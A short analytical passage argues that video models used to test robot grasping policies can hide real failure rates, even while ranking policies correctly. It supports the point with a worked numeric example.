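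A video model's missing physical laws are hardest to notice when the model is used to test robot policies. Mei and colleagues consider such testing a promising way to avoid expensive trials on real robots and say it need not make the results less reliable, which is too optimistic for tasks that depend on contact. Suppose policy A really grasps an object in 90% of attempts and policy B in 60%, and the video model wrongly shows half of the missed grasps as successes. The generated tests then give 95% and 80%. The better policy still ranks first, so the video model is good enough for choosing between them. But B appears to fail in 20% of attempts when it really fails in 40%, and an engineer who relied on that figure could put an unsafe robot to work. If the video model turned every missed grasp into a success, the two policies would tie at 100%. A few dozen trials on a real robot would expose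 the error.
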